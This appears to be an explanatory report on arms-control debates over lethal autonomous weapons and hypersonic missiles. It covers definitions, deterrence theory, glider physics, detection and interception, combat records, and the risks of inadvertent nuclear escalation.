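# Arms control proposals for lethal autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles

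## What the two weapons are and why advocates treat them together

China, Russia, the United States and several other countries are developing lethal autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles, and have begun to field some of them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. In the arms-control debate, a hypersonic missile is one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course on the way. Although the two have little in common technically, arms-control advocates group them because they think either could help turn a conventional war between nuclear powers into a nuclear one. They want governments to slow the development of both until limits are in place. Michael Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a report for the Arms Control Association in Washington, gives the fullest statement of that view.

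No treaty deals specifically with either weapon. New START capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, including the few hypersonic warheads on intercontinental missiles, but it expired in February 2026. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed to keep working on autonomous weapons for two more years. That fell short of the negotiations the UN and many governments had asked for, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

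### Autonomous weapon systems

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start from the definition that the US Defense Department wrote in 2012 and revised in 2023. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In military usage, "engage" means attack.

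Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the human's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes three such roles in its *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Many guided missiles work this way, steering themselves to a target the pilot has picked. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons also covers supervised weapons, provided they need no further human input to attack.

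Israel's Harpy, a munition several decades old, is a simple example of an autonomous weapon. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives into the radar and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but which radar the Harpy hits, and when, depends on which one happens to be switched on. This troubles critics because the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. Conversely, many of the drones in news reports are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses every target.

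The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear than the definition suggests. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep armed forces from using them that way. The same hardware can therefore count as either type, depending on a rule that outsiders cannot see.

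Diplomats have also had trouble with the term. They discuss it in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Adding "identify" makes the class slightly smaller than the American one. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a final report that includes an agreed characterisation of these weapons, as its Dutch chair told delegates in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American wording may change too. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update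 its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic means faster than Mach 5, five times the speed of sound, or roughly a mile per second. Every intercontinental ballistic missile flies that fast, and such missiles have existed since the 1950s, so speed does not distinguish the newer weapons. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts on an arc through space, so a defender who has measured part of the arc can work out where it ends. The newer weapons spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere and use the air to steer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons identifies manoeuvrability as the difference and adds that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead.

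One of the two types of hypersonic missile is the glide vehicle, which has no engine of its own. A rocket carries it up and releases it, at an altitude Klare puts at 40 to 100 miles, and its shape gives it enough lift to skim along the upper atmosphere for a long distance. Russia's Avangard is a glide vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead and rides on the SS-19, an old intercontinental missile with room for six ordinary warheads. Each SS-19 will reportedly carry only one Avangard. Russia announced that it had activated the first two in December 2019.

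A hypersonic cruise missile is powered by a scramjet, an engine that draws in air at supersonic speed to burn its fuel. Because the missile has to carry that fuel, it has less range than a glider, so the crew must launch it from closer to the target. Russia's Tsirkon, which ships and submarines can fire, has an estimated range of 300 to 700 miles.

Russia's Kinzhal, the missile that brought the word "hypersonic" into reports of the war in Ukraine, fits neither type. It is an air-launched ballistic missile that can manoeuvre in flight. Even Klare calls it a ballistic missile in one chapter and a glide vehicle in another. Any agreement to limit hypersonic missiles would have to settle whether Kinzhal is one.

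### Deterrence and strategic stability

The case against both weapons rests on a theory about why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons on each other. The theory centers on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. A surprise attack cannot disarm a country that has this capability, so an attacker would only bring on its own destruction. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving. Shannon Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a companion report from the same association, notes that such forces are valuable because they evade detection.

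Klare observes that strategic stability has no accepted formal definition, but the term usually covers two conditions. Crisis stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that none has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces.

Crisis stability can fail when a leader expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Suppose the leader thinks there is a probability *p* that the adversary is about to launch a nuclear attack. Let *S* be the country's loss if the adversary strikes first, and let *F* be its loss if the leader strikes first and the adversary retaliates with whatever survives. If the leader waits and no attack comes, the loss is zero. The expected loss is then *pS* from waiting and *F* from striking, so a first strike seems better only when *p* is greater than *F/S*.

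When both sides have secure second-strike forces, *F* is almost as large as *S*. If, purely for illustration, *F* is 95 and *S* is 100, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack to strike first. If the leader's country then acquires a weapon that can find and destroy much of the other side's hidden force, retaliation shrinks, *F* falls to perhaps 50, and the leader needs to be only slightly more than 50 per cent sure. The adversary can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to act early. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side may come to believe that it has to strike first, and a conflict can start that neither had planned.

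A weapon can also affect a leader's estimate of *p* directly. A leader who mistakes a conventional attack for a nuclear one will estimate *p* far too high, and a leader with ten minutes is less likely to correct the mistake than one with an hour. Analysts therefore call a weapon destabilising if it threatens the other side's means of retaliation, or if it shortens or confuses the decision to use them. The model shows the direction of the pressure on leaders but not its strength, and many leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the calculation showed.

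Countries can disagree about whether the same weapon is stabilising. Vladimir Putin presented Avangard in 2018 as an answer to the 2002 US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited missile defences. On that account, Avangard restores a credible Russian second strike because the glider can dodge interceptors. Some US analysts reply that Russia could use it just as well to hit critical targets quickly in a first strike, while others argue that Russia will deploy too few to matter.

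### Klare's report

Klare, a former professor of peace and world security studies, first wrote the report's six chapters as articles for the association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, between December 2018 and December 2020. In September 2019 he asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, about computerised nuclear command. Shanahan replied that nobody was keener on military AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the one area that gave him pause. Klare found the same mixture of haste and worry throughout official writing on new military technology.

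The 2023 report covers four technologies: autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated systems for battlefield command. Klare chose them because they could threaten strategic stability and human control and were closest to use in combat. He argues that armed forces are turning these technologies into weapons much faster than anyone is assessing the dangers or agreeing on limits, and that governments should slow down.

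In 2020 an Air Force general in charge of global strike operations said that the service had not yet settled how it would use the hypersonic weapons it was developing. A year later the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, called the case for them "somewhat of a question mark". These statements show haste about military usefulness, which is a different failing from neglect of nuclear risk. A US commission on AI published a 756-page report in 2021 that, by Klare's count, gave four pages to reducing the risk of unintended escalation. Klare also describes a case in which the risk was assessed first and the assessment changed the programme. The Pentagon once planned to put conventional gliders on Minuteman and Trident missiles, but largely dropped the idea under pressure from Congress, because an adversary might have mistaken them for the nuclear versions.

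The two weapons have also developed differently since 2023. Klare expected much larger hypersonic budgets, and the US request rose from $4.7 billion for 2023 to $6.9 billion for 2025, but it fell to $3.9 billion for 2026. Autonomy has moved as Klare feared. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The new text, described by Bloomberg reporters in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions.

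That sentence of doctrine also contains the best reason for treating the two weapons together. Faster weapons leave commanders less time, so they hand more of the work to machines, a link Klare makes explicitly for hypersonic missiles. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020), the article behind the report's last chapter, also describes swarms of autonomous craft and salvos of hypersonic missiles destroying the same targets early in a war, such as radars, missile batteries and command centres. Some of these also serve nuclear forces, and leaders who lost them might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

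Treating the two weapons together is less useful for designing remedies. A treaty can name and count hypersonic missiles, and few countries have them. Autonomy is harder to name and count because it depends partly on software and standing orders, and the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals.

### The argument in four premises

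The stability argument does not depend on autonomous weapons harming civilians, and is separate from the humanitarian argument that Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and their allies make in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The humanitarian argument concerns unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, and would hold even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

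Klare does not number the steps of the stability argument, but it needs four.

1. The weapons speed up or blur combat. Speed means less time between warning and impact, or between one move and the next. Blur means that the side under attack cannot tell what is happening, for instance whether an incoming missile is nuclear. Much depends on the comparison: a glider arrives in minutes where a subsonic cruise missile takes hours, but no sooner than a ballistic missile.

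2. Speed and blur raise the chance of nuclear use. This is a claim about how frightened leaders behave, and no war has tested it. Russia has fired Kinzhals at Ukraine without nuclear escalation, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in error. The claim also has to hold on balance, since Bugos allows that new technology might improve early warning and so steady a crisis.

3. The result could be catastrophic for humanity. Klare writes of "Armageddon", and a former acting US Navy Secretary, Thomas Modly, has called hypersonic weapons an existential threat to the United States. Sceptics answer that countries have lived under nuclear missiles for decades, and that a conventional warhead threatens nobody's existence.

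4. Restraint is achievable and would lower the risk. These are two claims, and they can come apart: rivals may agree most easily to the measures that change least. Klare reports that experts doubt the major powers will sign treaties of the Cold War kind, and so proposes a sequence that starts with informal talks and ends, if trust grows, in binding limits.

The argument depends on some of its four claims more than others. Someone who thinks humanity would survive a nuclear war still has good reason to want fewer ways of starting one. Doubts about whether restraint would work weaken the argument more, because governments have no reason to slow down alone if no available agreement would reduce the danger.

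## What hypersonic missiles can do that older missiles cannot

Hypersonic missiles add the ability to change course far from the target, and they fly low enough that ground radar detects them late. How much this matters depends on the sensors and interceptors of the country under attack. Claims that these missiles speed up or blur combat rest partly on physics, which outsiders can check. The claim about speed is weak, because a ballistic missile on the same rocket can arrive sooner.

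### Boost, glide and dive

A boost-glide missile starts out like a ballistic missile. A rocket burns for a few minutes and releases the glide vehicle, which coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters it, pulls out of its fall and levels off. The vehicle then glides toward the target and dives when it is near. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated such a flight with data from the HTV-2, a glider that the US military tested in 2010 and 2011. Launched on a large Minotaur IV rocket, the simulated glider levelled off after about ten minutes. By then it was 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second, or about Mach 20.

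From that point the glider loses speed. The air that holds it up also drags on it, and engineers express the exchange as the lift-to-drag ratio, *L/D*. The HTV-2 had a ratio of about 2.6, meaning 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag. Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), give the equations for level flight, from which it follows that a glider slows at a rate of

*g* × (1 − *V*²/*V*ₑ²) ÷ (*L/D*)

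Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *V* is the glider's speed, and *V*ₑ is about 8 kilometres per second, the speed at which an object orbits the Earth without lift. The term in brackets accounts for a faster glider needing less lift to stay up. At Mach 10 the formula gives a loss of about 3.2 metres per second every second, so the glider slows by one Mach number in roughly a minute and a half. In the 2021 simulation, a glider that started at 6 kilometres per second had lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres.

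A glider loses more speed when it turns. It has to bank, which directs part of its lift sideways, so it sinks into thicker air to get enough lift to both turn and stay up. Wright and Tracy calculate that a glider at Mach 10 that swings 30 degrees to one side and then back to its original heading shifts its path sideways by only about 100 kilometres, but the distance it can cover before slowing to Mach 5 falls from 985 kilometres to 565. An intercontinental glider that starts at Mach 20 can lose much more speed and still keep going, so it can veer well over a thousand kilometres off its original line. Claims about manoeuvrability are therefore hard to assess unless they specify a speed and a range.

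### Two thousand miles in five minutes

To support the worry about warning time, Klare writes that a defender might have as little as five minutes, the time a glider would take to cover 2,000 miles. Covering that distance, about 3,200 kilometres, in five minutes would require an average speed of 10.7 kilometres per second, or roughly Mach 35, but the tables in the same report list speeds from Mach 5 to a little over Mach 20. The required speed is also well above the orbital speed of 8 kilometres per second, so the glider would have to direct its lift downward to avoid climbing into space.

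The table compares that figure with those for more realistic flights over the same distance. It uses 300 metres per second for Mach 1, as Wright and Tracy do for these altitudes.

| Missile | Speed | Time for 2,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Glider as Klare describes it | 10.7 km/s (Mach 35) | 5 minutes |
| Glider at a steady Mach 20 | 6 km/s | 9 minutes |
| Glider that starts at Mach 20 and slows with drag | 6 km/s, falling to 4.8 | 10 minutes |
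| Ballistic missile on a flattened arc | 5.4 km/s when the rocket burns out | 11 minutes |
| Ballistic missile on the most fuel-efficient arc | 5.0 km/s when the rocket burns out | 16 minutes |
| Glider at a steady Mach 10 | 3 km/s | 18 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 0.25 km/s | About 3½ hours |

The ballistic times come from the standard orbital equations and leave out air resistance and the boost phase. The missile leaves at about 38 degrees and peaks near 700 kilometres on the efficient arc, compared with 20 degrees and near 300 kilometres on the flattened one.

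Even the slower glider times are optimistic, because a glider that starts at Mach 10 slows to Mach 5 within about 1,000 kilometres and could not hold Mach 10 for 2,000 miles. Of the missiles whose ranges Klare's tables give, only Avangard could fly that far. The Mach 20 glider arrives sooner than a missile on the efficient ballistic arc largely because a more powerful rocket launches it.

Tracy and Wright removed that advantage by modelling both kinds of missile on the same Minotaur IV rocket at intercontinental range. The ballistic missile on a flattened arc arrived first, followed by the glider and then, modestly later, the ballistic missile on the ordinary arc. They conclude that hypersonic weapons will not shorten delivery times between the United States, Russia and China, though this depends on using the flattened arc. At shorter ranges, flattened ballistic missiles still arrive before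 gliders, but by less, as Tracy argues from the same model in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021). A glider that starts at Mach 8 is no longer hypersonic after about 500 kilometres.

### What a defender can see

Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 miles on the efficient arc climbs so high that a radar beside the target could in principle see it about 12 minutes before impact. Wright and Tracy estimate that a glider at 30 to 40 kilometres would come into view only about 400 kilometres away. That leaves a little over two minutes if it is still at Mach 10, and about four and a half if it has slowed to Mach 5. Klare's five minutes, though wrong as a flight time, is therefore about right as a warning time for a country that has only ground radar near the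 target. Radars closer to the attacker would give more warning. Sayler (2024) notes in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, that such late detection may leave the defence time for only one attempt at interception.

The United States and Russia have used early-warning satellites alongside ground radar since the 1970s, and China was reported in 2021 to be developing its own with Russian help. The satellites' infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of large rockets, which launch both ballistic and boost-glide missiles. The Congressional Research Service expects that the United States would probably detect a glider's launch but could not predict its path afterwards.

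The glider also glows, because friction and compressed air heat its surface to well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light it would give off and compared this with what US satellites can detect. The older satellites need about 20 kilowatts per steradian (the power an object radiates in a given direction). In their calculations, a glider that started at 6 kilometres per second stayed above that level for its first 19 minutes, covering about three quarters of its maximum glide range. The newer satellites, on the best public estimate, need only about 6 kilowatts per steradian, and the glider stayed above that for almost the whole glide. By the time it fell below that level, it had slowed to 1.6 kilometres per second and could still reach an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

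Candler and Leyva (2022) questioned these numbers. In *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, they redid the calculation with a more detailed simulation of the hot air around the vehicle and found weaker emissions. Tracy and Wright (2023), in a reply under the same title, welcomed the new data but noted that the emissions were still strong enough for modern US sensors to detect. The glider therefore remains visible, though by a smaller margin than first calculated.

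US officials have been more pessimistic. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said in 2018 that hypersonic targets were 10 to 20 times dimmer than those the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit. Sayler reports that defence officials consider existing ground and space sensors insufficient to detect and track the weapons. Part of the disagreement is about what the sensors are for. Guiding an interceptor requires precise, continuous tracking, while warning of a surprise attack requires only detecting that something is coming. Wright and Tracy accept that satellite data might be good enough for warning but not for guiding an interceptor. Nuclear stability depends more on warning, though an alert that doesn't identify the missile's target or warhead type can itself be dangerous.

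### Getting past missile defences

The strongest argument for gliders is that they can evade missile defences, especially those that work in space. US interceptors for long-range missiles and the ship-based SM-3 cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres, because the air would heat their sensors too much. The THAAD system, which covers the edge of space, cannot intercept below about 40 kilometres. A glider slower than about Mach 10 flies beneath the reach of all three. Russia wanted this ability for its Avangard glider, although a ballistic missile can also defeat interceptors in space by releasing decoys.

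Patriot and similar systems are based near the target and hit the missile in the lower atmosphere as it dives. Wright and Tracy calculated when such an interception can succeed. An interceptor needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target, and the acceleration a vehicle can achieve grows with the square of its speed. Using estimated weights and shapes for both vehicles, they found that the interceptor has to fly at least as fast as the target. The best current Patriot interceptor reaches about Mach 6, so a glider has to stay above Mach 6 during its dive to evade it. Because the glider slows on the way down, it must start the dive at about Mach 10. To glide 1,000 kilometres and still have that speed, it would have to begin the glide at about Mach 13, which takes a much larger rocket.

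A manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle, a warhead that rides on an ordinary ballistic missile and steers only in the last part of its flight, offers another way past Patriot. The United States was testing such warheads during the Cold War. Wright and Tracy compared the two options for ranges up to 3,000 kilometres, assuming a 700-kilogram vehicle in each case:

- If an aircraft can carry a missile of about 3,000 kilograms, a glider fast enough to evade Patriot has a range of only about 400 kilometres, while the steerable warhead can reach about 1,000.
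- With a total weight of about 5,000 kilograms, a slower glider that Patriot could catch reaches about 3,000 kilometres, against 2,000 for the warhead. Over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, the glider takes about 30 per cent longer to arrive.
- If designers can make the steerable warhead lighter than the glider, which is likely because it spends less time in hot air, its position improves further.

According to Wright and Tracy, the US Congressional Budget Office also judged in January 2023 that hypersonic gliders and ballistic missiles with steerable warheads would have similar capabilities in a conflict, but that gliders could cost a third more than such missiles of the same range.

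Hypersonic cruise missiles have engines that hold their speed steady, but jet fuel cannot push them much beyond Mach 7 or 8, according to Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (2024). Air passes through the engine in under a thousandth of a second, and as speed rises, the energy the fuel adds shrinks relative to the energy of the incoming air. These missiles turn more easily than gliders in mid-flight and weigh less for the same range, but they take longer to arrive and are too slow at the start of the dive to evade the best Patriots. Wright and Tracy therefore consider them poorly suited to destroying missile defences early in a war, one of the main jobs the US military wants hypersonic weapons to do.

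### The case for a real advantage

When the Union of Concerned Scientists published its paper, the Pentagon's director of hypersonics research and several independent experts told Breaking Defense (2021) that it was wrong at every step. They argued that a glider is harder to track and shoot down because it can manoeuvre much more than a ballistic missile, even one with a steerable warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that officials say classified data show better performance than the public models predict, but outsiders cannot test that claim. One known error in the public models overstates the gliders' performance. The models use the wedge-shaped HTV-2, while the newer American glider is a cone with an estimated lift-to-drag ratio of 2.2, so it would probably fly less far and turn less well than the HTV-2.

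Supporters such as General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, also say that hypersonic missiles could let the United States strike distant, defended or urgent targets, like missiles on trucks, when other forces were unavailable, could not get through or were less suitable. A bomber or a subsonic cruise missile might arrive hours later, after the target had moved.

Much of the disagreement over the value of gliders depends on which missiles they are compared with. Today's long-range ballistic missiles do not manoeuvre on re-entry, so a glider's path is harder to predict, and it can also fly below defences that intercept missiles in space. Critics instead compare gliders with ballistic missiles that carry steerable warheads and fly flattened arcs, which countries could build but mostly have not. Gliders offer much less advantage over these missiles at equal cost. Limits on gliders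 alone would not restrict these alternatives.

In 2021 China tested a hypersonic glider that a rocket first placed into orbit and that reportedly circled the globe. According to the Congressional Research Service, experts think such a system could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the sensors that watch the northern routes, and so reduce warning time. The glider reportedly missed its target by about 24 miles, far too much for a conventional warhead. This is the clearest case in which hypersonic technology could take away warning that a defender now has, though the novelty lies as much in the orbital approach as in the glider.

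### The record in combat

Kinzhal, the air-launched missile that Russia has used against Ukraine, has the best-documented combat record of any missile labelled hypersonic. But it is a ballistic missile, so its record is a poor guide to how gliders would perform. According to Wright and Tracy, it steers with fins during re-entry and reportedly reaches Mach 10 and a range of about 1,500 kilometres. In this it resembles the steerable warheads that critics propose as a cheaper alternative to gliders.

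Ukraine's air force said in May 2023 that it had shot down a Kinzhal with a Patriot, and the Pentagon confirmed it. In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Ukraine had so far in the war intercepted 28 of 111 Kinzhals and two of six Zircons, the Russian cruise missile also spelled Tsirkon. These are wartime figures from one side, and Russia has disputed Ukrainian claims about Kinzhal. A Patriot battery protects an area with a radius of a few tens of kilometres, so many of the missiles that got through may never have come within its reach. The figures are enough to show that these missiles can be stopped, but the overall rate of about one in four does not measure how often a Patriot succeeds when it fires.

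Zircon is a true hypersonic cruise missile with a reported speed of Mach 5 to 6. Russia may have first used it in early 2024. Defences intercepted two of six Zircons, which fits Wright and Tracy's prediction that terminal defences can intercept such missiles, but six launches are too few to confirm it.

Two other missiles are also called hypersonic but are not gliders. Russia first fired its Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile with several warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and Vladimir Putin said it flies at Mach 10. Iran calls its Fattah hypersonic and says it fired the missile at Israel in 2024 and 2025. The version it described is also a ballistic missile, with a warhead that can steer. None of these attacks shows how a glider such as Avangard or China's DF-17 would fare against a modern defence.

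### What the three powers have built

Russia has deployed Avangard on a small number of intercontinental missiles and has also fielded Kinzhal and Zircon. China has deployed the DF-17, a missile with a glider and a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. Its DF-41 intercontinental missile may also be able to carry a nuclear-capable glider. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had developed a bomber-launched version of the YJ-21, an anti-ship ballistic missile that the Pentagon classes as hypersonic.

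The United States has concentrated on conventional hypersonic weapons with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres. These are harder to build than nuclear ones because a conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target. After several failed tests, the Air Force said in early 2023 that it did not plan to buy its ARRW glider, and it turned to HACM, a cruise missile with an estimated range of about 500 kilometres. In February 2024 Sayler reported that the Pentagon still had no formal acquisition programme for any hypersonic weapon and was building prototypes to help it decide what the weapons were for. By May 2026 the Army, Navy and Air Force each had a boost-glide programme, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Pentagon had given no total for its 2027 hypersonic budget request.

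## How a hypersonic strike could be mistaken for a nuclear attack

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side attacks with conventional weapons, intends to keep the war conventional, and frightens the other side into using nuclear ones. The idea is older than hypersonic missiles. Barry Posen set it out in a 1991 book, *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject. Klare and other advocates of arms control think that hypersonic missiles make it more likely. Their argument has five steps:

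1. Early in a war, one side fires conventional hypersonic missiles at the other's radars, missile batteries and command posts.
2. The defender has only minutes between warning and impact.
3. In those minutes it cannot tell what warheads the missiles carry, which country they will hit, or whether they are aimed at its nuclear forces.
4. It fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
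5. It launches nuclear weapons while it still can.

All five steps have to happen, so the sequence can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the sequence would run to the end in about 3 per cent of wars, which would still be an alarming risk of nuclear war.

### Early strikes and short warning

Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood, who directed the US Army's hypersonic work, openly described the early strike in 2020. He said that forces moving against Russian or Chinese defences would have to "create lines of penetration", and that hypersonic weapons do this. Lee (2022) explains why such weapons suit an attacker in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. A country that wants to seize territory before anyone can respond needs surprise and gains a lot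 from destroying air defences in the first minutes, whereas a country already defending itself can use slower weapons in large numbers.

*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) concluded that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on systems that also serve nuclear forces. Other weapons can carry out these attacks, but hypersonic missiles add to the danger if they can reach targets that other weapons cannot. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *Understanding Hypersonic Weapons* (Bugos and Reif, 2021), names buried command posts, mobile missiles and anti-satellite weapons as such targets. It is uncertain how many there are, since ballistic missiles with steerable warheads could hit many of them too.

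An earlier ballistic missile also left little time for warning. The Pershing II, a nuclear missile with a steerable warhead that the United States stationed in Europe in the 1980s, could strike Moscow within minutes. In 2020 Ryan McCarthy, then US Army Secretary, compared hypersonic weapons to it. Bugos and Reif write that in the time available a government has to detect the attack, work out what is coming, debate a response, send the orders and have them carried out. They expect hurried officials to overestimate the attack, especially if those officials think their means of retaliation are in danger.

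Lee writes that hypersonic missiles might leave leaders a quarter of the time they now have to respond, and that they would have to adopt "launch on warning", firing before the incoming missiles land. A cut that large is plausible for a country that relies on ground radar, but not for the United States or Russia, which also have early-warning satellites.

The attacker may also feel rushed. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig (2019), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a study for the United Nations, point out that a country with a few gliders in fixed silos could easily lose them all in an attack. It would be under pressure to keep them on high alert and launch at the first sign of an attack.

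### Warhead ambiguity

The ambiguities in the third step have different causes and remedies. *Silver Bullet?* (Acton, 2013) examines them in detail as part of a study of US plans for fast, long-range conventional strikes. Warhead ambiguity means the defender cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. US intelligence believes China's DF-17 can carry either. Radar can measure the missile's speed and course but cannot identify its payload.

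A missile's warhead is ambiguous if the attacker has a nuclear version of the missile, or could have one without the defender knowing. The United States says that its hypersonic missiles will carry only conventional warheads, but Lee doubts that a rival would rely on that assurance in a crisis unless inspections confirmed it.

Congress faced this problem before any country had deployed a glider. The George W. Bush administration wanted to hit distant targets quickly without using nuclear weapons. For 2007 it requested $127 million to put conventional warheads on some Trident II missiles, which submarines carry with nuclear warheads. Lawmakers were concerned that Russia might mistake the launch of a conventional Trident for a nuclear attack. Congress refused most of the money, then turned down a request for $175 million for 2008 and put $100 million into general research on fast long-range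 strikes instead.

The Air Force had a similar plan for retired Minuteman and Peacekeeper missiles, which would have carried either ordinary conventional warheads or gliders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CRS Is Still Negative on Conventional ICBMs*, the Air Force tried to reassure sceptics by developing separate bases and cooperative measures, and it planned to rename the missiles. Lawmakers still associated them with nuclear war. The Navy continued to study conventional intermediate-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2017).

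The episode shows that governments take warhead ambiguity seriously enough to give up a weapon over it. But the Trident is a ballistic missile, and Bugos and Reif acknowledge that subsonic cruise missiles raise the same problem. Gliders might have reduced the ambiguity if all of them had carried conventional warheads, because a defender could then have inferred the type of warhead from the flight path. Russia ended that possibility by arming its Avangard glider with nuclear warheads.

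Countries can confuse conventional and nuclear missiles even before launch. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, calls this an underappreciated and growing danger. For example, China's DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, can reportedly carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes two possible mistakes. The United States might take conventional DF-26s for nuclear ones and believe that China was preparing a nuclear strike. It might also hunt down DF-26s that it thought were conventional and accidentally destroy nuclear weapons.

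Russia's Oreshnik strike on Dnipro on 21 November 2024 shows how a warning can help prevent a missile strike from being mistaken for a nuclear attack. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads. A Russian risk-reduction centre sent the United States an automatic message 30 minutes before the launch, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. He added that Russia had no obligation to give notice because the missile is not intercontinental. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief warning and said it had not changed its nuclear posture, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. Janes reported that the Pentagon had also been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack. Ukraine first accused Russia of firing an intercontinental missile, and according to SpaceWar it was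 still testing the debris to identify the missile and its warhead.

A warning could work easily in this case because Russia wanted the United States to know, the target was in a country without nuclear weapons, and US intelligence had been expecting a launch. An attacker who hoped to surprise American air defences would be unlikely to announce the strike half an hour ahead, and American officers might not believe a message that the warheads were conventional.

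### Destination ambiguity

Destination ambiguity means that a country cannot tell whether a manoeuvring missile is heading for its territory. Lee gives the example of a US strike on terrorists in northern Pakistan. Three nuclear powers would detect the missile, and none could be sure that it was not the target. Lee discusses the case under target ambiguity, but it fits destination ambiguity better because the uncertainty is about which country the missile will hit.

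Observers cannot be sure which country a hypersonic missile will strike while the missile, at its current speed and position, could still reach more than one. This problem is most serious with intercontinental gliders. Slower regional gliders cannot turn far enough to leave much doubt about the target country, except near a border.

Hypersonic gliders have made a missile's target distinctly harder to predict because they can turn in flight, whereas a ballistic missile follows an arc that shows where it will land. Cruise missiles can also turn, but a government that detects a subsonic one has much more time to watch its course.

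How long the doubt lasts depends on the country's sensors. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig thought that satellites and radars might lose sight of a glider for most of its flight, though Tracy and Wright's later calculations suggest that modern US satellites would not. Countries with poorer satellites would remain unsure for longer. The attacker could tell them where the missile is going, but Borrie and colleagues warn that the message might not arrive or might not reassure them enough.

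### Target ambiguity and entanglement

Target ambiguity means the defender cannot tell whether an attack is aimed at its nuclear or conventional forces. Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, has aircraft and short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and outsiders do not know whether Russia keeps nuclear warheads there. If NATO bombed these forces to protect its troops, Russia might think NATO was trying to destroy part of its nuclear arsenal.

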